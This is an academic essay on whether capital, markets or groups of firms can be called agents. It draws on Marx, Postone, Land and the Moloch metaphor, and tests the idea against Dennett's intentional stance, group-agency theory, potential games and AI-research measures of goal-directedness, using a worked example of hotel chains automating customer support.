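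Scholars disagree about how much agency Marx's analysis leaves to capital. In *Capital*, Animate Assembly's entry on the concept, Rebecca Carson credits capital with "quasi-subjectivity" and a capacity to act independently of human agency. Her reasons are that capital consists of the stored results of what people have done, and that exchange comes to organise production as a whole once people have to sell their labour to live. But she also writes that for Marx capital's agency is always an appearance that hides the real relations between people. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "act independently" means independently of any particular person, as a traffic jam does.

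### The capitalist as capital personified

In the same chapter, Marx describes the capitalist as "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". A person functions as a capitalist only in so far as the sole motive of his operations is to gain more and more wealth in the abstract. The consciousness and the will belong to the person, and Marx is describing a role that the person may fill more or less completely.

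Marx writes that the owner alone decides how to divide his surplus-value, and calls the division "his deliberate act". Of £3,000, an owner might reinvest 80 per cent, or £2,400, and live on the rest. Early in the eighteenth century, a Manchester manufacturer who offered his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to talk about it. Later manufacturers spent freely, partly because they enjoyed it and partly because a display of wealth helped them borrow. Marx describes the richer capitalist as torn between accumulation and enjoyment, a conflict that would make no sense if he were merely capital's instrument.

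Personification is meant to explain why people with very different characters run their firms in much the same way. A cautious Quaker and a reckless gambler who both own cotton mills will both reinvest, and we would miss this pattern if we only listed each owner's private motives. But the owners' shared role can explain the pattern without any agent behind that role. Goalkeepers everywhere stay close to their goals because of the rules of football and the wish to win.

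### Competition as an outside force

Competition keeps owners in the role. Marx says it makes each owner feel the laws of capitalist production as "external coercive laws", because an owner has to keep enlarging his capital just to preserve it. He explains the long hours in English factories the same way, since he thought they did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist".

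Marx gives his evidence for this in a footnote. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for legislation. They deplored conditions in their industry, but wrote that no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent those conditions. As Marx reads the petition, competition kept any one firm from voluntarily limiting children's hours.

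When cotton became expensive, manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten the working time in their mills for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the small employers' expense. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for it.

This is explanation by aggregation, and it meets the checklist fairly well. Marx names the actors and quotes a petition in which they say what they want. He gives the rule that links their choices: a pottery that sends children home early loses business to potteries that don't. That rule leads to long hours throughout the industry, although the petitioners would have preferred shorter ones. The account doesn't require capital to want anything, because the external force on each pottery comes from the other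 potteries.

Marx might object that competition enforces these laws but doesn't create them. Small farmers at a village market also compete, yet none of them has to double in size to survive. Competition forces growth only when owners produce for profit and most people have nothing to sell but their labour. This is a fair objection to treating competition as a complete explanation. But these conditions are facts about who owns what and which contracts courts enforce, and an explanation by aggregation can include them.

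Competition also doesn't explain everything that factory owners did. Marx reports that they campaigned against the Factory Act of 1833 and in 1835 got the government to propose lowering the age at which childhood legally ended from 13 to 12. These owners acted together, for a purpose they stated openly. Other owners, who had obeyed the Act, complained to Parliament about rivals who broke it.

### Postone's blind Subject

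The historian Moishe Postone took the phrase "automatic subject" more seriously than most. Hegel had described history as the development of Spirit, a subject that gradually comes to know itself. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács identified that subject with the working class. In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), Postone argues that Marx identified it with capital. This subject exists only in capitalist society and, unlike Hegel's Spirit, is not conscious of itself. It consists of social relations that people create by working and exchanging, and that then dominate all of them, including employers.

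Postone wanted to explain why enormous gains in productivity have not freed people from work to a similar extent. His answer is a "treadmill". Suppose an hour's weaving normally produces 20 yards of cloth and adds $1 of value to each yard, or $20 in total. One mill installs looms that produce 40 yards an hour. It can still charge $1 a yard, so it brings in $40 an hour. Once every mill has the new looms, 40 yards an hour becomes normal and the value added falls to 50 cents a yard. An hour's weaving again adds $20 of value, even though it produces twice as much cloth, and a mill that had kept its old looms would get only $10. Each mill then has a reason to look for faster looms again.

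Postone thinks people's separate motives can't explain capital's movement, even when added together, because the movement has a direction that nobody gave it and the motives depend on it. For example, a mill owner wants more value per hour only in a society where people get what they need by selling things.

Still, the treadmill works through the separate decisions of mill owners. Each owner wants the $40 or fears the $10, and the fall in price comes from what the others do. Someone who rejects Marx's theory of value can tell nearly the same story with ordinary costs and prices. Institutions do shape what people want, and this is important, but it is also true of monasteries and armies, and few people conclude that an army's customs are a subject. The treadmill also leaves room for change, which the word "Subject" tends to hide. Factory workers in rich countries no longer work the 12-hour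 days that Marx described, partly because of the laws he wrote about. Postone could answer that hours might have fallen much further. That seems right, but the reason they didn't may be that people chose to buy more things, or that employers had more bargaining power than workers, and his argument doesn't separate these possibilities.

Postone thinks the Subject really exists, so his claim is more than shorthand. But a Subject that knows nothing can't foresee an outcome, so it can't be an intending agent under the definition taken from Curren.

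Micaloni applies the idea to Marx's account of machinery. On this reading, capital gradually takes subjectivity away from factory workers by reorganising production so that less depends on what they know and decide. A support worker who used to judge refund claims and now reads out the system's decision would be a modern example. But the managers who rearrange the work have their own reasons for doing so, since they get more consistent decisions and staff who are easier to replace have less bargaining power.

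### Compulsion through circumstances

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau takes his title, *Mute Compulsion* (2023), from a phrase in *Capital* about how economic relations keep workers subordinate without open force. Theories of power often divide it into the ability to hurt people (violence) and the ability to shape what they think (ideology). Mau adds a third kind, economic power, which works on people's surroundings. Whoever controls what others need to live can often get them to comply without threatening or persuading them.

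A hotel support worker with bills of $1,800 a month and $900 in savings can hold out for two weeks before she has to accept whatever job is on offer. With $10,800 in savings, she can hold out for six months. The employer has far more power over her in the first case, even if the employer's wishes, the wage and her opinion of the job are the same in both.

Mau distinguishes vertical relations, between those who control the means of production and those who don't, from horizontal relations of competition among firms and among workers. Both kinds persist when the individuals change. If a kinder manager takes over the hotel chain, the support worker still has to pay her rent and the chain still has to match its rivals' costs. Impersonal language about capital's power is meant to explain this persistence.

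An individualist can explain the compulsion by listing what people own, what they owe and what else they could do, though not by listing motives alone. Mau's account therefore mainly adds a requirement to explanation by aggregation, which is to describe people's starting positions. Economists' models often take these as given. In the layoff trap, for instance, the share of income that displaced workers recover is just a number, η. Mau would ask why so many people have so little to fall back on, and the answer involves property law and welfare policy, which particular governments made and can alter.

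Degen (2026), in *Mind Control Without Controller*, also describes power without a person in charge. Degen treats commodities, money and capital as media, roughly as language is. They coordinate who does what and impose their own logic on the people who use them. An entrepreneur may sincerely believe that her product helps people, but to sell it she has to compete and then accumulate. Degen sees this as control that arises from how people deal with one another, and no privileged class had to plan it.

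Degen explicitly rejects the literal claim. Value remains "ultimately a product of human agency", and the automatic subject is not a "non-human actant" alongside human ones. Degen uses the language of agency to explain why people experience their own arrangements as an alien force. They can't see how their purchases and sales produce the pressure they feel, so the pressure looks natural. Degen finds the same mistake in talk about AI. People see a translation program as an independent mind because they don't see the millions of human translations it learned from, or the badly paid workers around the world who prepare such data.

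Degen's account explains well why quasi-agents are tempting, but it is less convincing about the absence of a controller. Degen's example is social media, where platforms earn money from advertisements and so rank posts by how much attention they get. Nobody selects each post to manipulate the public, but somebody at the company decided that the software should rank posts by engagement, and could change it. Degen concedes that platforms can rearrange their algorithms to suit their economic motives, but replies that the pressure to make a profit sets those motives. How far this excuses the managers depends on how much choice they have. They are in control in any ordinary sense if a less inflammatory feed would cost the platform 1 per cent of its revenue, but mostly not if it would bankrupt the company.

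The comparison with cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback, needs similar care. The word comes from the Greek for a steersman, and Degen pictures capital as steering without a steersman. Competition corrects individual firms, since one that stops cutting costs tends to lose ground to others. But steering also requires a target, such as a helmsman's course or a thermostat's set temperature, and M – C – M′ has none. It grows unless something stops it. Degen acknowledges that workers' resistance and natural limits, among other things, might do so, and says the same history could be written as a struggle against capital's movement.

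### Moloch and the fish farmers

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander personifies coordination failure as Moloch, a god he borrows from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where it stands for everything cruel in modern life. Alexander asks who keeps the system going if everyone hates it, and says the poem's answer is Moloch. He adds that nobody literally believes in the demon, and that thinking of the system as an agent "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent".

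The underlying explanations are about incentives. In one, 1,000 fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700 a month, until a farmer called Steve switches his off.

| Farms without filters | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
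|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

A farmer always gains $299 by switching off his filter, since he saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water. By the time 400 farms have done it, Steve earns less than he did when every farm ran its filter, but he would earn even less if he alone switched his back on. The layoff trap has the same structure.

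Alexander does not mean the demon literally, so individualists have no claim about a real agent to refute, but they can still ask what the name "Moloch" adds. It helps people recognise one pattern in arms races, overfishing and competitive overwork, and may stop them looking for a villain. The drawback is that it covers problems with different solutions. A $300 fine for running a farm without a filter would keep the lake clean, with only an inspector needed to enforce it. If a coordination failure is one where no firm gains by breaking an agreement, the firms can solve it just by meeting to make one.

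Describing competition as a huge monster also seems to affect how large a remedy people look for. Alexander hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end such competitions for good. But he also lists ordinary things that restrain them, including spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination through governments or custom, which is what the potters of Staffordshire asked for.

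### Land's runaway process

The British philosopher Nick Land describes capital as an agent in the literal sense. He holds that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process, which uses people to build more of itself. His essay *Machinic Desire* (1993) describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from human resources. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) quotes later passages in which he defines capitalism by its relation to itself, which he calls "auto-promotion", and says that growth is its essence.

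Land uses this language to explain a historical direction. Over several centuries, markets have paid for better machines, better machines have enlarged markets, and more of the calculating has moved from people to devices. Each inventor or investor had a local reason, but to Land these reasons look like the means by which something larger came about.

Self-amplification is common in nature, and it doesn't require an aim. A forest fire dries out the wood ahead of it, which then burns more easily. The fire spreads, uses up its surroundings and is hard to put out, but it has no plan, and it goes out when it runs short of fuel. As with the loop between operators, vendors and model builders, whether the process keeps accelerating depends on how strong its links are. Land in effect assumes that they are strong enough in capitalism as a whole, but he doesn't show it.

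The idea that the future causes present events fails Elster's demand for a mechanism, unless it means that people anticipate the future. That version is partly true. Investors who expect very capable AI pay for data centres now, and their spending makes such AI more likely. But people hold these expectations in the present, and some of them may well be trying to bring that future about. Land's account makes these people look like instruments, although they are among the best candidates for intending agents.

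### Capital as a learning program

Carissimo and Korecki, researchers at ETH Zurich, try to formalize the idea. They define capital as "a historical agential system" that arises within social life and is embodied in "quantified value and that which pursues its maximization". Their ten propositions use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

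The model begins with an agent and an environment. The agent receives observations and takes actions, and the record of both is its history. Formally, the agent is a rule λ that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history so far, and the environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe next. The first proposition is that capital is a historical agential system, and its smallest instance is one agent together with one environment.

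In the next propositions, capital comes in countable units, such as cents, and each unit makes certain observations and actions possible. A hotel chain with $8 million can buy a support system that a chain with $8,000 can't. Some actions generate new units. Units can form groups, such as a company's funds. Carissimo and Korecki call these groups partitions and measure a partition's agency by how many units it contains. According to several further propositions, the available actions and observations change over time, and some situations never return once left.

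The tenth proposition supplies the goal. The agent that controls a partition tries to increase

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the capital that the partition gains in period *t*, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. Suppose one plan brings in 10 now and nothing later, while another brings in 3 in every period. With γ = 0.9 the second plan is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and the agent prefers it. With γ = 0.5 it is worth only 6, and the agent takes the 10.

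Agency is an assumption everywhere it appears in this model. The definition already includes the word "agential" and something that pursues maximisation. The first proposition repeats the assumption, and the smallest instance of capital is defined to include an agent. The goal of accumulation is also stated as a proposition, though it needed to be derived from people's behaviour. Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that their definition is self-referential and defend it as a way to study the system as a whole. They also present the propositions as conditions that a particular system would have to satisfy. The model can therefore describe what it would mean for capital to be an agent, but it can't show that the economy contains such an agent.

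The formal definition of an agent also requires very little. A coin flip that selects between two actions with equal probability, regardless of what happened before, satisfies the definition of λ. Only the goal adds anything of interest, and it belongs to whoever controls each partition. If the partitions are hotel chains, the tenth proposition is roughly what economists already assume about firms.

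It doesn't follow that capital as a whole pursues its own growth. The ten firms in the layoff trap all obey the tenth proposition, yet together they end up with less than if none of them had automated. An agent that wanted more total capital would have stopped them from automating.

Carissimo and Korecki also give an informal reason to think that capital has something like a will of its own. Most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars, yet capital keeps growing through pollution and arms sales. They acknowledge that it can also grow by improving nature and that trade does better in peacetime. The mismatch between what most people want and what happens is real, but we should expect it from externalities, as with the fish farmers who all want a clean lake but still pollute it.

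Their comparison of capital with AI is more cautious than the title suggests. They count capital as artificially intelligent only to the extent that its decisions come from quantitative optimisation, as when a recommendation algorithm turns user data into advertising revenue. They hold that people also act on ethical values, which can't be reduced to numbers. Even where capital does run on optimisation, they regard it as no more capable of intent than a language model's output. So although they call capital an agential system, they don't claim that it is an intending agent.

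Their measure does track something that could change. Suppose the five hotel chains let profit-maximising software, instead of managers, decide how many support workers to keep. More of the industry's decisions would then come from optimisation, and managers' reluctance to dismiss people would no longer slow dismissals. The industry would fit the as-if description better, though somebody at each chain would still have chosen what the software maximises.

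## Tests of whether an aggregate is an agent

Carissimo and Korecki build agency into their definition of capital, so we can't use their model to find out whether capital is an agent. For that, we need a test that, at a minimum, a person should pass and a falling stone should fail. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several such tests, but things that hardly anyone would call agents pass some of them.

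### Prediction by beliefs and aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the idea of an "intentional system" in *Intentional Systems* (1971). His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance uses what the thing is built to do, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

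Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, then predict that it will do what would further its goals if those beliefs were true. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires, so a company can qualify without having a brain.

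A hotel chain does well on this test. Suppose it wants cheaper customer support without losing guests, and believes that AI can handle lost receipts but not disputed bills. We can then predict which requests it will automate first, how it will respond if the vendor raises its price, and what kind of complaint would make it bring back human staff.

The strategy works on almost anything, which makes it a weak test of agency. Dennett applies it to clams, and to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and used this idea to work out how to protect a water pump. Because lightning passes the test, passing it is little evidence that capital is an agent.

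The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under his "unity condition", we may speak of wants and beliefs only when they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Because one stimulus always produces one movement, saying that the animal wants food adds nothing to the explanation. Another animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and these episodes share only a tendency to bring it food. Bennett thinks his condition rules out thermostats, although he accepts that it is a matter of degree.

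Owners gain when costs fall, which can explain actions as different as automating a call centre, moving it abroad and lobbying against a labour law. Someone who regards capital as an agent could try to meet the condition by explaining all three with "capital seeks to grow". But that explains them no better than the owners' gains do, and owners are people who really do want something.

A pattern's ability to survive disturbances may be another sign of agency. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's remark that the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". For example, a guest whose taxi breaks down finds another way to the hotel. Competition can survive disturbances too, but this doesn't show that it has an aim, since Pettit's ball has none and its path between the rows of posts can also survive them.

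### Whether a group has views of its own

In *Group Agency* (2011), Philip Pettit and the philosopher Christian List say an agent needs representations of how things are, aims for how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. They illustrate this with a small robot that finds cylinders lying on a table and stands them upright. A group agent also needs a way to keep its views and aims consistent with one another, which is hard to do.

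Suppose the three directors of a hotel chain agree that it should buy an AI system if, and only if, the system can do the work and will save money.

| | It can do the work | It will save money | Buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are linked in this way, no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers if it accepts any consistent views from the members, counts the members equally, and settles every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question.

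The board can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on whether the system works and, separately, whether it saves money, and letting those two results decide whether to buy it. It would then buy a system that two of its three directors would have rejected. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right. Everything the board does still depends on its members, but we can't infer its view on a question from their views on that question.

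A market has no equivalent of that board. Suppose five hotel chains each plan to win 30 per cent of the bookings in the same city. Their plans add up to 150 per cent, so some of them must fail. If the chains were departments of one firm, somebody would have the job of resolving the conflict, but as separate firms they find out about it when their rooms stay empty.

List and Pettit's conditions are strict enough to distinguish a firm from a market, but deciding whether a particular group meets them still takes judgment. A chain's marketing department may promise guests a human representative while its operations department dismisses the last ones, and it is unclear how many such conflicts a firm can contain before it no longer has a single view. Procedures can also be a formality. If the founder decides everything and the board merely signs the minutes, the agent is the founder rather than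 the firm.

An industry can also contain a group agent without being one. A hotel association that holds votes, adopts positions and hires lobbyists may well pass the tests, but that alone doesn't make its members' separate staffing decisions the association's own.

### A quantity that firms seem to maximise

Economists often ask only whether a group behaves as if it were maximising something. The two hotel chains in the opening section behave as if they were maximising the number of chains that have automated. Whenever either chain automates, its own profit rises by $1 million and that number rises by 1, so both end up automating. But their combined profit falls from $20 million when neither has automated to $18 million when one has and $16 million when both have.

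The layoff trap has a similar score. What follows is a derivation from the profit equation in *The AI Layoff Trap*, not a result quoted from the paper. Write *L* for the number of positions in each firm and Π₀ for a firm's profit when nobody automates. Firm *i* then earns

πᵢ = Π₀ + *L*(*s*αᵢ − ℓᾱ − *k*αᵢ²/2).

A slight rise in αᵢ changes this profit at the rate *L*(*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*αᵢ). Now define

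*P* = *L* Σ[(*s* − ℓ/*N*)αᵢ − *k*αᵢ²/2],

where Σ means the sum over all *N* firms. *P* changes with αᵢ at exactly the same rate as the firm's profit. Whenever a firm does something that raises its own profit, it raises *P* by the same amount, and the equilibrium is the point where *P* is highest. Adding up the firms' actual profits gives something else:

Σπᵢ = *N*Π₀ + *L* Σ[(*s* − ℓ)αᵢ − *k*αᵢ²/2].

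Total profit differs from *P* only in the constant *N*Π₀ and in having ℓ where *P* has ℓ/*N*. *P* includes the sales each firm loses because of its own layoffs, but not the sales its rivals lose because of them.

In the next table, the same seven firms start at the jointly best rate of 35 per cent and move one by one to 65 per cent. Each firm has one position, and total profit is the gain over a world without automation.

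| Firms that have moved to 65% | *P* | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.164 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 1.209 | 0.384 |
| 4 | 1.344 | 0.249 |
| 7 | 1.479 | 0.114 |

Each move raises *P* by 0.045 and lowers total profit by 0.045. No firm pursues *P*, which also changes with the number of firms. *P* matches total profit only when there is a single firm (*N* = 1), and so no group to explain.

If *a* is the rate that each firm would choose on its own, *P* equals a constant minus (*kL*/2) Σ(αᵢ − *a*)². Maximising *P* therefore just means bringing every firm's rate as close as possible to the 65 per cent it would choose anyway.

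Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley described the general case in *Potential Games* (1996). A game has a potential if we can give every combination of choices a number such that, whenever one player changes its choice, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A combination with the highest number is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing its choice alone. If there are finitely many combinations and players take turns making changes that benefit them, they must eventually stop, because the number can't keep rising.

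Monderer and Shapley gave an example of competing producers with a potential function, asked what the firms were jointly trying to maximise, and wrote that they had no answer. In the layoff trap, the answer is simply that the firms aren't jointly trying to maximise anything. A system can maximise or minimise a quantity without trying to, as a soap bubble does when it forms the smallest surface that can hold its air.

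### Aggregates that maximise nothing

Some groups don't even have a potential. Suppose a famous hotel chain earns $1 million more when its customer support differs from an imitator's, while the imitator earns $1 million more when the two are alike. Both start with human staff. The famous chain switches to AI to stand out, and the imitator follows. The famous chain then returns to human staff, and the imitator follows again. Each of the four moves raised the mover's profit by $1 million, so a potential would have risen by $4 million in total. But both chains are back where they started, so a potential would also have to be back at its original value, which means none can exist.

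In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every consumer is perfectly rational, their total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. Individual rationality guarantees little more than that total demand changes without sudden jumps, that it depends only on relative prices, and that the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. A whole market therefore need not behave like one rational person.

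For example, Anna and Ben each have $30 to spend on meals and taxi rides. Anna cares mostly about meals and Ben mostly about rides.

| | Anna buys | Ben buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals cost $2, rides $1 | 15 meals | 6 meals, 18 rides | 21 meals, 18 rides |
| Meals cost $1, rides $2 | 18 meals, 6 rides | 15 rides | 18 meals, 21 rides |

Each of them chooses sensibly. When meals are cheap, Anna has money left for rides, and when rides are cheap, Ben has money left for meals. But suppose we mistook the two for one person with $60. At the first prices, this person buys 21 meals and 18 rides, even though 18 meals and 21 rides would have cost only $57. At the second prices, the person buys 18 meals and 21 rides, even though the other bundle would now have cost $57. Each choice implies a preference for the bundle rejected in the other, so nobody with fixed tastes who likes both goods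 would make both choices.

Economists often model an economy with a "representative agent", one imaginary household or firm whose decisions stand for everyone's. Alan Kirman criticised this practice in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), arguing that there is no good reason to expect a group of rational individuals to act like one rational individual. Even where a representative agent fits current behaviour, it may react to a new policy differently from the people it stands for. It may also prefer one outcome when all of them prefer another.

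*P* illustrates that last possibility. An imaginary owner who maximised *P* would choose 65 per cent for all seven firms, but every actual owner would prefer them all to be at 35. An economist who mistook *P* for the owners' interests would oppose the tax that could get them out of the trap.

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that a group need not behave like one person. Total demand would look like one consumer's, though, if an extra dollar led everybody to buy the same extra things. Firms are easier to add up than households. If they take prices as given and affect one another only through prices, then firms that separately maximise profit also maximise their total profit at those prices. "The industry maximises profit" can therefore be a good approximation. It fails in the layoff trap because each firm's layoffs reduce what the others can earn. Markets don't automatically maximise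 something, so anyone who says that capital as a whole maximises its own growth has to show that growth is what it maximises.

### Measures from AI research

AI researchers want to know whether a program is pursuing a goal, partly because a capable program with the wrong goal could be dangerous. Some have turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input, while an agent description states what it is trying to achieve. They begin with even odds and ask how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description. The probability that the system is an agent is then

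agent likelihood / (agent likelihood + device likelihood).

Suppose a hotel chain's staffing record has a probability of 0.004 if the chain is pursuing a goal, and 0.001 if it is following a fixed rule. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the chain is an agent is 0.004/0.005, or 80 per cent. But suppose the observer had forgotten the rule "copy the market leader", and including it raises the record's probability under a fixed rule to 0.02. The probability that the chain is an agent then falls to 17 per cent, although its behaviour has not changed.

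Orseau and his co-authors tested their method on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and whatever lay directly ahead, while in the agent descriptions the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Some paths fitted a device description better and others an agent description. They regard a thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". For a program that plays the board game Go, the goal of winning is far simpler than a list of everything the program would do.

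As the hotel example suggests, the answer depends on what the observer knows and which descriptions they consider. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition "relative" in the subtitle. The layoff trap would be another borderline case, since "maximise *P*" is no simpler than "each firm automates 65 per cent".

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

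In the main example, a mouse on an icy floor can choose to go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, and choosing left 30 per cent. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it starts choosing left. The researchers identify decisions by finding which behaviour responds to such changes, and goals by finding which outcomes the behaviour still responds to when those outcomes have no further consequences.

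A thermostat on its own fails this test, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. It passes if we include its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and his co-authors conclude that simple agents get much of their direction from whatever created them.

This approach suggests a good way to tell a competitive sector from a group that acts together. In the seven-firm example, one automated position costs its own firm 0.05 in sales and costs the rivals 0.30. If the cost to rivals rose to 0.40 and nothing else changed, a body that maximised the firms' total profit would cut automation from 35 to 25 per cent. Firms deciding separately would stay at 65 per cent, because none of them takes the cost to rivals into account. A lack of response would therefore show that the sector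 does not aim to maximise total profit.

However, the result depends on what we measure. If we recorded only the price of AI and the sector's average automation rate, we would see automation rise whenever AI got cheaper, and the whole sector might look like one decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail may affect whether their method finds agents. Their method can also merge agents that share a goal. In one of their examples, a person and a robot want the same result, and the method wrongly treats their decisions as belonging to one agent. It could make the same mistake with two charities that both want cleaner rivers but never communicate.

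*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition for what it calls "functional agency", which concerns how a system behaves, not whether it experiences anything. The paper notes that AI researchers generally apply looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans. A system could therefore meet the conditions for functional agency and still be very far from the intending agent of Curren's definition.

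*Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly behaviour points to a goal. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues the goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by guessing at random. A prediction's score is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Random guessing scores −0.69 and assuming that the mouse wants cheese scores −0.50, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that always went to the cheese and 0 for one that moved at random.

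The researchers also found that even perfect behaviour scores lower when the goal is easy, because more of the alternative behaviours would have succeeded by accident. This matters for claims about capital because, in a boom, almost anything investors do may make their total wealth grow. The growth is therefore weak evidence that anything was aiming at it.

The measure can also give a group a high score for a goal that none of its members is pursuing. Suppose each of the seven firms can choose only between 35 and 65 per cent, and all choose 65. For the goal of maximising *P*, the sector gets the highest possible score, 7 × 0.69, or about 4.9. It also gets 4.9 for the goal of maximising total profit, even though the firms' choices produce the lowest possible total profit, because the measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues note this and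 suggest adding a minus sign for results worse than chance. That would rule out total profit as a candidate goal, but the sector would still have a high score for *P*, which no firm is pursuing.

Researchers also can't calculate the measure just by watching a system. They have to try other behaviour in the same environment and see what happens, which is easy for a simulated mouse but hardly possible for an economy. The choice of variables matters here too, because any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

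### Five cases compared

Critch's definition of an agent is looser than any of these. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he suggests that a process running on a group of agents could count as an agent if it met two conditions. The boundary between the process and its surroundings must cut across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and the process must tend to keep working when somebody interferes with one of those agents. He advises readers not to use the definition in his post, because treating such processes as agents would cause more confusion than it was worth.

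That advice seems good. A rumour involves only part of what each person does, and it usually keeps spreading even if one person refuses to repeat it. It could count as an agent on Critch's definition, but we learn more about how far it will spread by asking who talks to whom.

The following table applies the stricter tests to five cases. The cartel is a group of firms that have agreed on a common automation rate and can punish members that exceed it.

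| | Intentional stance | Group agency | As-if maximisation | Formal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Passes Dennett's test but fails Bennett's, because one simple rule predicts everything it does | Has a reading and a target, but no members whose views could conflict | Passes, because it keeps the room close to the set temperature | Borderline as an agent or device; adapts only if we include its designers |
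| Single firm | Passes, because a few aims predict many different decisions | Usually passes, because managers can settle conflicts between departments | Roughly passes if its managers consistently seek profit | Passes, because it changes its plans when it learns that their effects have changed |
| Cartel | Passes while the agreement holds, because the common aim predicts restraint | Passes if members form joint plans and can correct one another | Maximises members' total profit if punishment works | Passes, because it responds to losses that members impose on one another |
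| Competitive sector | Gains nothing, because the firms' own aims already predict the result | Fails, because nobody forms or corrects a common view | Sometimes passes, as with *P*, but the quantity can change when firms merge | Can look like an agent in averages, but ignores changes that matter only to the firms jointly |
| Capital as a whole | Unproven, because owners' aims predict the same broad pattern | Fails, because owners have conflicting plans and no way to reconcile them | Unproven, because nothing guarantees that the total maximises anything | Unproven, because nobody can run the necessary experiments |

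The contrast between the cartel and the competitive sector is the most informative, because both can consist of the same seven firms with the same owners. Suppose the firms sign an enforceable contract that limits automation to 35 per cent. An auditor checks their payrolls and fines any firm 0.10 for each position over the limit, which is more than the 0.045 it could gain. If layoffs later become more harmful to rivals, the members meet and lower the limit to 25 per cent. The owners want what they wanted before, but they now have a way to form a common plan and make one another keep to it.

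Those additions leave traces, such as contracts, meetings and payments, so anyone who claims that a sector acts as one agent can look for them.

The thermostat shows why counting the tests something passes is a poor way to decide whether it is an intending agent. It does better than capital on some tests because it is simple enough for us to know what it keeps steady, yet nobody thinks it intends anything or would hold it responsible for what it does. An aggregate that passed every test for goal-directed behaviour would still need foresight, effort and power to count as an intending agent.

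### What would favour the quasi-agent view

Carissimo and Korecki claim that nobody can explain capital's apparent will "in terms of its constituents". If that were true, a full account of the people and firms involved would leave out something that affects what happens. The best evidence for the claim would be an accurate prediction that doesn't follow from their incentives, selection among them, or the rules they share.

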